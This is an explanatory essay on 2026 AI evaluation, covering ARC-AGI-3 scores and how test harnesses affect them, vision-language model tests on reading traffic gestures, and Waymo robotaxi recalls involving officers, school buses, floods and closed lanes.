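When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March, all the leading models scored below 1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.37%, GPT-5.4 0.26% and Claude Opus 4.6 0.25%. Their successors GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 did little better. ARC Prize reviewed 160 recordings of their games and reasoning to find out why for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

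Some of the failures resemble the error with the five-legged dog. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how the models kept mistaking new games for Tetris, Pong and other classics. GPT-5.5 decided that a game about combining keys might be Breakout because it had brick-like shapes at the top, and wasted its actions on that theory. Other failures were compositional. In a game about painting, Opus 4.7 had worked out by its fourth step that one action rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never combined the two to line up the container and reproduce the target picture.

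Scores then rose very quickly. Opus 4.8 reached 1.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% (Alberto, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*). In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and solved five games that no earlier model had solved, performing at or above human level on four of them. The foundation released the most recent results on 4 December (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

| Model | Reported (2026) | Standard test (%) | With reasoning kept between moves (%) |
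|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.25 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Summer | 7.8 | 38.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2 | – |

### What the harness changes

The two columns of scores differ because of the harness, the software that feeds a model its inputs during a test and may keep notes or memory for it. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness let Astra carry forward any notes it wrote. The other harness, called a provider adapter, also kept the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed old material when the conversation got long.

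Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far in crediting the software for the 99.9%. The adapter contains no knowledge of the games and makes no moves, so every rule that Astra discovered came from the model. Running Astra with and without the adapter is closer to testing someone with and without a working memory of the last few minutes.

The results at different levels of reasoning effort support this. With the standard harness, Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, it was between 98.4% and 99.9% at all four levels from medium to maximum. Extra effort helps a model that loses most of its reasoning after each move, because it has to redo much of it, but medium effort is enough when the model can keep its conclusions. The adapter run that scored 99.9% also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000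 for the best standard run, because the model finished the games in fewer actions.

A harness can also contain solutions that people worked out. In an earlier test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game using a harness that researchers had built by hand for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The 97.1% reflected the researchers' understanding of the game more than the model's. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer, as long as the tester reports them along with the cost.

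By that standard the adapter scores are legitimate, and they better reflect what people get when they use these models as agents. The standard scores are better for comparing models from different companies, though they can still favour one company's way of handling memory. Keeping the reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 7.8% to 38.3%, above the standard score of Opus 5. A comparison of two models therefore needs scores from the same harness, because a 30-point increase could come from a new model or from a change in what the old one retains.

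### Better reasoning or training for the format?

The games in the official ARC-AGI-3 test are new to the models, but the type of game is now familiar, since developers have known from the launch in March that the benchmark rewards exploring, guessing a rule, testing it and planning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and could have trained it on similar games, though no evidence shows that it trained on the test's own games. ARC Prize credits the improvement to stronger logical reasoning. Opus 5 turned puzzles into algebra and worked out equations for reflections, which ARC Prize had not seen a model do before.

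Witness, a set of interactive puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, offers some evidence on which explanation is right. Ning keeps the games private, so developers can't prepare for them directly. Opus 5 had scored about 20 times as high as its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on ARC-AGI-3. It improved far less on Witness, where its score of 43.4 was a statistical tie with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. It stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning regarded this as the expected result of training on a particular genre of game.

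Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one weak result on one unusual game could be an accident. Opus 4.8 had beaten Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games despite trailing it badly overall. Ning later agreed that the improvement on Witness was broader than the single game suggested, but still much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. However, even without special training, a modest improvement in play can look enormous on ARC-AGI-3 because its scoring squares a model's efficiency. A model that goes from using ten times as many actions as a human to twice as many rises from 1% to 25% on the levels it completes.

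A very small model can gain a lot from learning a puzzle format. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a 75-million-parameter network trained from scratch only on ARC puzzles, in about four hours on one chip. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles. Each puzzle has its own rule, so the network can't have memorised the answers, but it had learned what kinds of rule such puzzles use. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it solved only about 17%. Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, so its skill at these puzzles depends much less on which version it is given.

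Other evidence suggests a broader improvement. James, in *[SOLVED!] My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, reports that Opus 5 was the first model to finish his text adventure, though he had adjusted the harness the night before. The ARC Prize team also points to mathematics, where AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a proof that training data can't have contained. But developers train their models on mathematics more heavily than on almost anything else, so success there may not show how far a model can go beyond its examples in a new field.

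The evidence fits a mixture of the two explanations. Training on many games can teach a model to experiment and to keep track of what it has learned, and those habits help in other games. The benefit seems to shrink as the games become less like the ones in training, much as Olmo 3's gains from copied test puzzles did. So the rise from under 1% to 81.2% in nine months overstates how much models have improved at unfamiliar problems in general, though they have clearly improved.

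A cleaner measurement would test successive models on many private games, using the same harness each time and recording how unusual each game's rules are. Witness has only some of these features. In *Mystery Game Puzzles*, from the research group Epoch AI, models must find the best next move in 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game. Epoch AI keeps even the game's identity secret, so developers can't tell what to train for.

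## Tests on gestures in traffic

To obey a man who waves cars through a red light at a marathon, a driver has to do six things:

1. Notice that the man is signalling.
2. Judge whether he has the authority to direct traffic.
3. Read the movement, which may last several seconds.
4. Decide whether it addresses this car or another one.
5. Rank it against the traffic light, the signs and anyone else's signals.
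6. Keep obeying after his arm comes down, until a new signal replaces the old one.

A model that got each of the six steps right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all six right only 74% of the time. Most experiments cover one or two of the steps, usually the first or the third, and use models from 2024 or early 2025. No published test of traffic gestures seems to include a leading model from 2026.

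### Noticing a signal

In *Understanding Pedestrian Gesture Misrecognition*, Tran, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied the first step and part of the fourth. They used JAAD, a public collection of 346 clips of pedestrians filmed from cars, each 5 to 10 seconds long. Only 23 of the clips are labeled as containing an explicit gesture to the vehicle. To these, they added 23 clips in which a pedestrian looked at the vehicle without gesturing and 23 in which the pedestrian did neither. In January 2025 they gave GPT-4o still frames from each clip and asked it to answer 1 for a clear gesture to the vehicle, 0 for none and 0.5 if it was unsure. They worded the question in three ways and took the majority answer.

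GPT-4o was wrong or unsure on 21 of the 23 clips with gestures and on 26 of the 46 without. One of the researchers watched these clips. In 16 of the 21, the gesture was quick and small, such as a hand raised at waist height that blended in with the person's clothes or walk. The other five gestures were easier to see and included a hand above the shoulder and an open palm with the fingers spread, so subtlety can't explain every miss. Some labels are also doubtful. JAAD counts nods as gestures, and the researcher could not find one of the nods even after several viewings.

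The errors on clips without gestures had other causes. Four of the misclassified clips showed unrelated movements, such as adjusting a hat. In 12, someone near the road looked at the car, and in 10, people were already crossing while the car was still far away. GPT-4o's explanations often mentioned that a person was facing the car, close to it or stepping into its path. The model seems to have inferred a signal from the situation when no one was gesturing, although a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer.

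The two error rates aren't directly comparable, because the team extracted 50 frames from each clip with a gesture and only 10 from each of the others. They meant the study to diagnose errors rather than measure performance, and 23 clips would be too few to measure it anyway.

### Rare signals and false alarms

The equal groups in that study hide a problem that a car would have on the road. Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, cite an earlier finding that pedestrians communicate explicitly in only 2.7% of road crossings. Suppose a detector catches 90% of real signals and correctly ignores 90% of crossings without one. Over 1,000 crossings, it would give

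true alarms: 27 × 0.9 ≈ 24

false alarms: 973 × 0.1 ≈ 97

Only one alarm in five would be real. For half to be real, the detector would have to raise false alarms at no more than 2.5% of the crossings without a signal. For nine in ten, the limit would be about 0.3%. A developer can make the detector raise fewer alarms, but it will then miss more real signals.

The danger of a false alarm depends on which signal the car wrongly detects. If a man adjusts his hat, a car that detects "stop" brakes unnecessarily, while one that detects "go" may drive into a crossing.

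The 2.7% is an average over ordinary crossings, and the rate varies a lot between situations. *Gesture Matters* (Mahdi, Rezaei and Merat, 2026) cites a virtual-reality study in which pedestrians gestured in 70% of their encounters with autonomous vehicles. At that rate, the same detector would give 630 true alarms and 30 false ones. An officer in the middle of a junction is also far more likely to be signalling than a pedestrian on the pavement. A car that recognises the uniform can therefore give more weight to its gesture detector, so the first step of the chain depends on the second.

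### Reading the movement

Bossen and colleagues tested the third step. They filmed one actor performing eight gestures, including "reverse", "follow", "hail" and a combined signal that stops the viewer while letting other traffic pass. He stood one or two metres from the camera in front of a white wall. The team split the one- to four-second clips into windows of eight frames, each about a quarter of a second long. They tested three small open models that could run on a single graphics card: VideoLLaMA2, VideoLLaMA3 and Qwen2.

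The team used three measures. For the first, the models captioned each window, and the team compared the embedding of each caption with that of a reference caption. They tried five prompts. One was blank, and the others ranged from a request to describe the person's body to an explanation that an AI system would use the answer to drive. Average similarity ranged from 0.31 to 0.59, depending on the model and prompt.

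Captions by licensed drivers also scored low, averaging only 0.54. People describe the same movement in different words, and a caption can match most of the reference's wording but get the meaning wrong. This measure therefore can't separate good interpretations of a gesture from bad ones.

The second measure is more useful. The models had to choose one of nine labels for each window, and the team calculated an F1 score, which reflects both how often a model is right when it gives a label and what share of that label's cases it finds. A perfect score is 1.

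| Source of the answer | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Captions by people | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Two of the models barely distinguished between gestures. Qwen2 answered "stop" for 56 of the 62 windows and "hail" for the other six, while VideoLLaMA2 answered "hail" for 53. VideoLLaMA3 recognised "stop" and "hail" fairly well but confused "reverse" with "stop".

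That last mistake is understandable, because the actor told the driver to reverse by repeatedly pushing both palms towards the camera, which in a quarter of a second looks much like a command to stop. One caption writer also took it for "stop or slow down", despite seeing the whole clip and its title. So the short windows probably caused some of the errors, and a person who saw only those windows might have scored below 0.70.

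For the third measure, someone acted out the captions for the "reverse" clip, and the team compared the poses with those in the original. The reference caption gave the closest match, and Qwen2's caption gave the worst. But the test used only one clip, and the person acting out the captions differed from the original performer in height and timing.

Eight clips of one man are too little evidence to show how well VLMs read gestures in general. The team left out GPT-4o because they wanted models that could run in a car without an internet connection. They also filmed 18 clips of real police officers directing traffic at a bicycle race but did not test the models on them. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) concludes that reading traffic gestures by vision alone is not yet reliable enough for safety-critical use, but it relies on this same pilot study, so it isn't independent confirmation.

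### Adding pose information

Showing a model where the person's joints are might make the movement easier to read. In the master's thesis *Enhancing Visual-Language Models in Zero-Shot Pedestrian Navigation Gesture Recognition*, Bossen (2025) tried this with VideoLLaMA3 on 118 new clips of one person in a car park, 1 to 20 metres from the camera. The model received whole clips this time. Bossen either drew a skeleton over the person or added sentences describing the position of the face and hands.

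Neither addition helped much. Without them, the model labeled 4% of the clips correctly. With them, it labeled between 7% and 10% correctly, and its F1 score stayed between 0.02 and 0.06. Answering "stop" every time would have been right for 22%. The model mostly chose "idle" or "attention", which together were the correct labels for 11% of the clips.

This is a weak test of pose information, because the software that located the joints found each hand in fewer than half of the frames. Bossen instead used cruder landmarks for the written descriptions, which left out the fingers and often gave the wrong palm direction. The experiment shows that poor pose data was not enough to make a model that could hardly do the task perform well.

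Pose data works much better in systems trained specifically on gestures. In *RSC-GestureNet*, Li, Gao and Fu (2026) trained a recogniser on a public set of videos of Chinese traffic officers performing eight official commands. The system tracks 17 points on the body over the last 32 frames, about two seconds, and gives less weight to joints that the tracking software locates with low confidence. It can withhold an answer when its own confidence is low. The team also added a training penalty for mistaking "stop" for a command to move.

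The recogniser was right 93.3% of the time. Always answering "no gesture" would score 56.6%, because officers in the videos are often not signalling, so the average F1 over the nine labels is a better guide. The recogniser's average F1 was 91.7%, compared with 8.0% for always answering "no gesture". On average, it identified the correct command 0.15 seconds after the officer began the gesture, not counting the time needed to locate the officer's joints or to brake.

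These results come from a fixed national code with training examples of every command. The code has no command for "reverse", so an officer's gesture telling the car to back up to the last junction would get a wrong label or none. A VLM could in principle work out such a request from the scene, which is the main reason to want one in the car. *FR-GESTURE* (Foteinos, Angelidis and colleagues, 2026) covers another fixed code, with 12 commands that emergency workers could give to ground robots.

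Ordinary pedestrians have no official code for their gestures. Mahdi and colleagues sorted 180 clips of people gesturing outdoors into "stop", "go", "thanks or greeting" and "no gesture". A simple classifier using the position and speed of the joints was right 87% of the time. It had most trouble with "stop", a hand raised overhead, because it looks similar to "thank you", a hand raised beside the head. The clips were easier to classify than gestures on a street would be, since the team had excluded ambiguous gestures and each video was cropped to a single person.

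Gestures also differ between countries. Mahdi and colleagues found some overlap, such as a bent-arm "stop" in Beijing that resembles one in their own clips. They chose broad categories partly to cope with regional variation. But they and the team that worked on Chinese police commands each tested on only one collection, so neither result shows how well a recogniser would work in another country.

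### Choosing an action

A car must also decide how to respond to the gesture. Kim, Afroogh and Jiao (2026) tested this in *SafeGesture* with 600 photographs of six hand gestures, including a raised palm, a fist and a thumbs-up. They combined each photograph with eight situations described in words, two of them on roads. The model had to name the gesture and choose one of five responses: stop at once, slow down or pay closer attention, get help, do nothing, or check with a human.

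An August 2024 version of GPT-4o named 98.4% of the gestures but chose the expected response in only 53.3% of cases. When a person was standing in a lane with moving traffic, it did so 47.7% of the time. Replacing the photograph with the name of the gesture raised its overall score only to 56.2%, so failure to recognize the gesture can't explain most of the errors.

The expected responses are open to dispute, because a small group of researchers agreed on them and no one measured how often other people would choose the same ones. In the lane with moving traffic, the researchers expected the car to slow down or pay attention for a thumbs-up, a fist or a pointing finger. At a pedestrian crossing, they expected it to do nothing about the thumbs-up and to check with a human about the fist. A careful driver might disagree with several of these choices. The test also had only 48 combinations of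 gesture and situation, so GPT-4o's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 66%. The descriptions never mentioned who the person was, so the test didn't cover the effect of the person's authority.

The types of error are more informative than the overall score. In 20.4% of cases, GPT-4o recognised the gesture but failed to recommend an intervention that the team thought necessary, and in 2.9% it recommended one needlessly. Qwen2.5-VL made the first error in 1.9% of cases and the second in 33.1%. A car that made the first error would drive on when it should slow down, and one that made the second would stop for no reason. The four open models in the test almost never chose to check with a human, although that was the expected response in a quarter of cases.

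VLADBench, a large set of questions about driving scenes, covers gestures in video. *Fine-Grained Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Driving* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2025) puts questions about whether a pedestrian is claiming the right of way in a group of 99 on the behaviour of pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users, and gives no separate score for gestures. GPT-4o scored highest in this group, with 58.79 out of 100. An answer in the requested format gets 20 points even if it is wrong, so if GPT-4o always used that format, it got 48 of the 99 questions right.

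In the same study, the team fine-tuned a small model, InternVL2-4B, on 1.4 million questions about driving and 1.3 million general ones. Its total score on VLADBench rose from 44.97 to 57.39, but its score on the 99 questions fell from 43.43 to 41.21, a difference of about three answers. More driving data evidently doesn't improve every driving skill. The experiment can't show what training on thousands of gestures would do, because the team didn't vary the number of gestures in the data.

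### Conflicting instructions

A police officer may point one way while a bystander points the other. Bossen's thesis includes 38 acted clips of such scenes, filmed from a Tesla with four cameras and lasting 12 to 56 seconds. The actors played police officers, firefighters, people in safety vests and civilians. Bossen proposed rules for what the car should do, in order of priority:

1. Stop for any solid obstacle, whatever anyone signals.
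2. Obey a "stop" signal from anyone.
3. Otherwise obey the person of highest rank: police officer, then firefighter, then someone in a safety vest, then civilian.
4. If this doesn't settle the matter, leave it to the driver's judgement.

The second rule makes sense because a bystander who shouts and raises both hands may have seen a child behind the car, but it would also let any prankster hold up traffic. The third rule has a similar weakness, since anyone can buy a safety vest. An early draft of the ranking placed people in vests above traffic lights and signs, so a stranger in a vest could have waved the car through a red light.

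Bossen ran out of time to test any model on these clips. Scoring a model would also be difficult, because the drivers in the recordings chose for themselves what to do. Bossen acknowledges that a model that disagreed with the driver might have made the safer choice.

None of these experiments tested whether a model continues to follow a command after the gesture ends. In the Chinese police videos, the correct label for an officer whose arms are down is "no gesture", even if the officer has just told the traffic to stop. A car that relied only on the current label might start moving again. To stay stopped, it would need a separate memory of the last command and a way to detect when that command no longer applied.

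A car's behaviour doesn't easily show which steps it has managed. Bossen describes a video in which a self-driving Tesla stopped for a woman who had walked up to the road, then drove on after she pointed to a parked car. The Tesla may have inferred that she was going to the parked car, or it may only have detected that she wasn't crossing. Two YouTube channels later tested this by having pedestrians approach or cross the road with and without hand signals. The cars sometimes reacted to the pedestrians, but the signals made no difference.

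## What robotaxis on public roads have shown

Robotaxis carry passengers without a driver, so they must respond to real officers and road closures, whereas most of the gesture tests used actors or short clips. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, has run a driverless service since 2020. US companies must report safety defects and certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Waymo's reports give dates and often describe what a car did just before it went wrong.

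### How Waymo's cars use a VLM

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes a design in which a VLM is only one part. A sensor encoder handles fast reactions. It combines input over time from cameras, radar and lidar (laser distance measurement) and produces a list of objects and embeddings of the scene. A driving VLM handles scenes that need more interpretation. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and fine-tuned it on driving data, so that Gemini's general knowledge could help with rare scenes. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning ahead. The lanes around it may be physically clear, but the VLM can signal that the car should turn round or take another route.

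Both parts feed one decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates possible paths for the car. At the marathon, the encoder would detect the man, the cones and the runners, and the VLM could add that the man is directing traffic. The decoder would then have to give his directions more weight than the red light. Waymo doesn't explain how the decoder settles such conflicts.

The full models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo uses them as "teachers" to train smaller "student" models that imitate them, a process called distillation. The students have the same overall structure, and a separate layer of software checks each path before the car follows it. Waymo reports that distillation preserves the large models' performance but gives no figures for rare scenes. A student could match its teacher in nearly all ordinary driving and still do much worse in rare scenes, such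 as those with burning vehicles.

### Generating rare scenes

Even a large fleet encounters some situations too rarely to learn much from them. In February 2026, Waymo announced a world model, a network that generates driving scenes for simulation. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos, and trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. The video training allows it to simulate things that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado, an elephant on the road or a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex.

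Engineers can change the simulated weather or time of day with a written instruction, rearrange the road and the other road users, or replay a recorded drive with the car taking a different path. They can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation that includes lidar. If a real car had lost sight of an officer for two seconds, they could in principle test what it would do if it lost sight of the officer for five or ten.

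This could fill some of the gaps in the training data, but engineers still have to think of a scene and decide what the car should do in it. A model that learned from videos may portray an unusual police signal badly if few of those videos show it. None of Waymo's published examples includes an officer directing traffic. One shows a flooded cul-de-sac, and two months later a real Waymo drove into flood water. Waymo didn't say whether it had trained its cars on simulated floods, but being able to simulate a flood evidently didn't guarantee that its cars would respond safely to one.

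### Five recalls

Waymo filed the five recalls below between December 2025 and November 2026. Because Waymo owns the fleet, it can carry out a recall of this kind by changing the software or the rules about where the cars drive, without bringing the cars back to a garage.

| Recall | Filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy at the time of filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084 | 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Moved off while a school bus was still showing its stop signals | Software update |
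| 26E026 | 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but didn't stop for flood water on faster roads | Restrictions on where and when cars drive |
| 26E035 | 2 July 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Software update and operational changes |
| 26E086 | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving |
| 26E087 | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Moved off after losing sight of an officer | Software update |

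Some of these failures happened because the software didn't recognise what was in front of the car. In others, it recognised the hazard but prioritised something else, or responded correctly at first but didn't sustain that response.

### Closed freeway lanes

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), the company's cars entered freeway construction zones 13 times in April and May 2026. In Phoenix, cars didn't recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. In the San Francisco Bay Area, cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane seven times on 18 May.

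The Phoenix cases were failures of recognition, but the cause in the Bay Area is less clear. Waymo says its cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone, so they may have detected the closure and entered anyway. Cones and closure signs are common on American roads, so rarity alone probably doesn't explain the failures. The combination of a closure with another hazard may have been what was unusual.

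Twelve of the 13 cases happened on two days. The cars run much the same software, so if one Waymo fails at a scene, every other Waymo that passes it that night may fail too. The 13 cases are therefore much weaker evidence about the range of closures that cause failures than 13 unrelated cases would be.

By 29 June, Waymo had updated every driverless car to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when it might be in one. Its cars still entered construction zones after that. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), citing the later filing, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway rides nationwide.

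On 6 November, a Waymo also tried to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*. Officers were doing this to clear debris. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* describes a video in which an officer steers into the Waymo's path as it tries to pass. The Waymo then stayed behind with the other traffic.

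News reports differ on the order of these events. Rivers writes that three cars entered a construction zone the day before the traffic break, while Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* describes three separate occasions in Burlingame. According to the dates in the filing, the three incidents happened three days after the traffic break.

No published account explains why the car tried to pass. Its software may not have recognised the patrol cars' movements as an instruction, or it may have treated the patrol cars as slow vehicles to overtake. The June update had improved the response to emergency vehicles only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, and that condition may not have applied on an open freeway with debris on it.

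### Hazards the cars recognised

The flood recall is the clearest case of a car detecting a hazard but not responding strongly enough, a failure that better recognition alone would not have prevented. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going.

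The school-bus failures came from a conflict between two sensible rules. A Waymo should stay stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, but it should also avoid blocking buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars stopped for a bus, then drove on when the software determined that they might be in its way. The rule about blocking buses had been in the software for some time, but the failures began with a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. This ordinary update broke behavior that had previously worked, even though school buses had not become rarer in the training data.

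Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this behaviour and finished updating the cars on 17 November 2025. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that in January the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 24 violations in total, the latest on 12 January. NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had failed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations in that inquiry happened after the update. The update addressed one particular conflict between rules, so those later violations may have had other causes.

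### The officer who went out of view

The failure most like the marathon scene happened on 8 May 2026, at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which covers recall 26E087, an officer signalled the Waymo to stop and it did. Cross-traffic then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

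Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a report Waymo filed on what is probably the same crash. The day is redacted, but the month and circumstances match. A Waymo in Austin stopped at a junction, waited for cross-traffic to clear and drove in. An officer had also directed a car on the other road to enter. The Waymo slowed to yield and was going 8 mph when the two cars collided. Waymo reported no injuries, but both cars needed towing. Waymo's report doesn't mention a stop signal to its car, so that detail comes only from accounts of the recall.

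The software had apparently recognised the signal, since the car stopped. It most likely failed at the last step of obeying a gesture, which is retaining the command once the signal is out of sight. Waymo's sensor encoder combines information over time, but Waymo hasn't disclosed how long the encoder retains an instruction. The software may instead have kept the instruction but treated the clear junction as a sign that it had expired. In either case, a rule against moving until the software detected the officer again would have kept the car in place.

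Platform Aeronaut reproduces a report of a similar but milder case from August 2025. A Waymo in Paradise Valley, Arizona, stopped for an automated flagger, a machine that lowers an arm to hold back traffic at roadworks. The arm came down on the front of the car, which then drove forward into it at 2 mph.

Waymo's cars stopped or began to stop for the school buses, the officer and the flagger, then moved off too early. A test that showed a model one short clip and asked what the signal meant would have missed these failures, because the model's first answer would have been correct each time. To detect them, a test would have to continue for several seconds after the signal and sometimes hide the person who gave it.

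Waymo began sending out an update for hand signals in mid-September, more than four months after the May crash, and finished on 6 November. No published results show how well the updated cars follow officers' signals.

### Which part was at fault

Only the filing on school buses traces a failure to a particular function, predicting other road users' behaviour, and even there Waymo doesn't specify which network was responsible. The filings on flooding and construction zones describe faults such as poor recognition or wrong priorities, but don't connect them to the sensor encoder, the driving VLM or the decoder. The published accounts of the two November recalls don't identify a component either.

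Several parts of the system could have caused the May crash. The VLM might never have represented the officer's command, and the car might have stopped only because of the cross-traffic. Or the VLM might have interpreted the command correctly and the decoder dropped it. The separate checking layer then allowed the car to move, perhaps because it checks for visible obstacles and not for instructions from police. The student model might also lack something its teacher had learned.

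These events are therefore evidence about a whole system, including sensors, maps, several neural networks, operating rules and remote staff. They show that such a system can fail in scenes that people usually handle, even when one of its parts draws on a web-trained model. We can't tell from them how often VLMs misread gestures, or whether a better VLM would have prevented the failures.

### Why the average can still be good

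Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* still cites a company count of over 1,600 collisions with police reports since 2020. Three were fatal, and the Waymo was not considered at fault in any of those three.

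An average over all miles mostly reflects ordinary driving. If a fraction p of miles involves rare scenes, then

overall crash rate = (1 − p) × rate in ordinary scenes + p × rate in rare scenes

Suppose that people cause one injury crash per million miles in both kinds of scene, and that one mile in a thousand is rare. Suppose also that a robotaxi has 0.17 crashes per million miles in ordinary scenes but 10 in rare ones, which makes it ten times as dangerous as a person there. Its overall rate is

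0.999 × 0.17 + 0.001 × 10 ≈ 0.18

This is still 82% below the human rate. Over 270 million miles, it would have about 49 injury crashes where people would have 270, and only about three of the 49 would be in rare scenes. (Apart from the 82% and the 270 million miles, the numbers are invented.)

This comparison also leaves out many of the failures, because it counts only crashes that cause injuries. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 closed-lane incidents, and no injuries in the Austin crash. People sometimes prevented worse outcomes, as the officers did on Interstate 280. The lack of collisions in those 11 incidents is also weak evidence that driving into a closed lane is safe. Even if the incidents were independent, a 24% chance of a collision in each would still leave about a 5% chance of seeing none.

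Waymo gave more than half a million rides a week in November, so even if only one ride in 10,000 passed an officer directing traffic, its cars would meet about 50 such officers a week. In a July letter, NHTSA (2026) told all driverless-car developers that emergency scenes are "not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" It described a pattern of cars driving into emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and failing to respond to flares, smoke and cones. NHTSA gave no counts, so the letter doesn't show how common such failures are or how developers compare.

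### What the public record leaves out

The filings list failures but not the times a car responded correctly. Eleven closed-lane incidents would be alarming if the cars had met 100 closures, but much less so if they had met 100,000. Waymo hasn't published that number, or the number of officers its cars have obeyed. Officials who spoke to the Police Executive Research Forum said that driverless cars don't always respond properly when officers direct traffic, but that doesn't provide a rate either. There is also no matching figure for human drivers, who also miss closure signs and pass school buses illegally.

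Failures can go uncounted too. The Austin crash entered the federal record because a vehicle needed towing, and a car that ignored an officer without hitting anything might never have appeared there. Some cases become known only because someone saw them. Passengers in another car drew attention to the traffic break with a video, and in a video report accompanying CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, a couple described a Waymo speeding through a construction zone. Waymo also finds some failures through its own monitoring, including the first known school-bus case, but it decides which of those count as defects.

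Remote staff make the software's own ability harder to judge. According to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, Waymo told a US senator that these workers advise the cars but do not steer or drive them. Their advice can still determine whether a car responds correctly. If cars met 100 officers giving improvised signals, interpreted 80 correctly without help, got 15 right after asking for advice and got five wrong, someone at the roadside would count 95 successes. That total matters more to passengers, but a test of whether a VLM understands improvised signals should count only the 80.

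Limiting where the cars drive can also hide a weakness. The June remedy made it easier for remote staff to help in construction zones and for Waymo to keep cars away from planned ones. After the flood, Waymo restricted driving where faster roads might be under water. While freeway rides are suspended, closed freeway lanes will cause few or no failures, even if the cars have not learned to recognise them.

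The evidence on Tesla's cars is weaker. In the informal tests described in Bossen's thesis, pedestrians' hand signals did not change how the cars behaved. A few filmed encounters are too few to estimate a failure rate. Pedestrians also lack a police officer's authority, so a Tesla that ignored their signals might still respond to an officer's.

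## What studies of internal representations show

A network can answer every familiar input correctly and still be organised in a way that fails on new ones. The function y = |x|, which makes negative numbers positive, is a simple example that Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, use in their experiments. One way to compute it is

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

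followed by multiplication by a slope k, which starts at 1. Suppose the rule changes to 0.25|x| and the network gets new examples only for positive x. Changing k to 0.25 is enough to fit them. Both halves of the function depend on k, so the network also becomes correct at x = −1, where it had no new examples.

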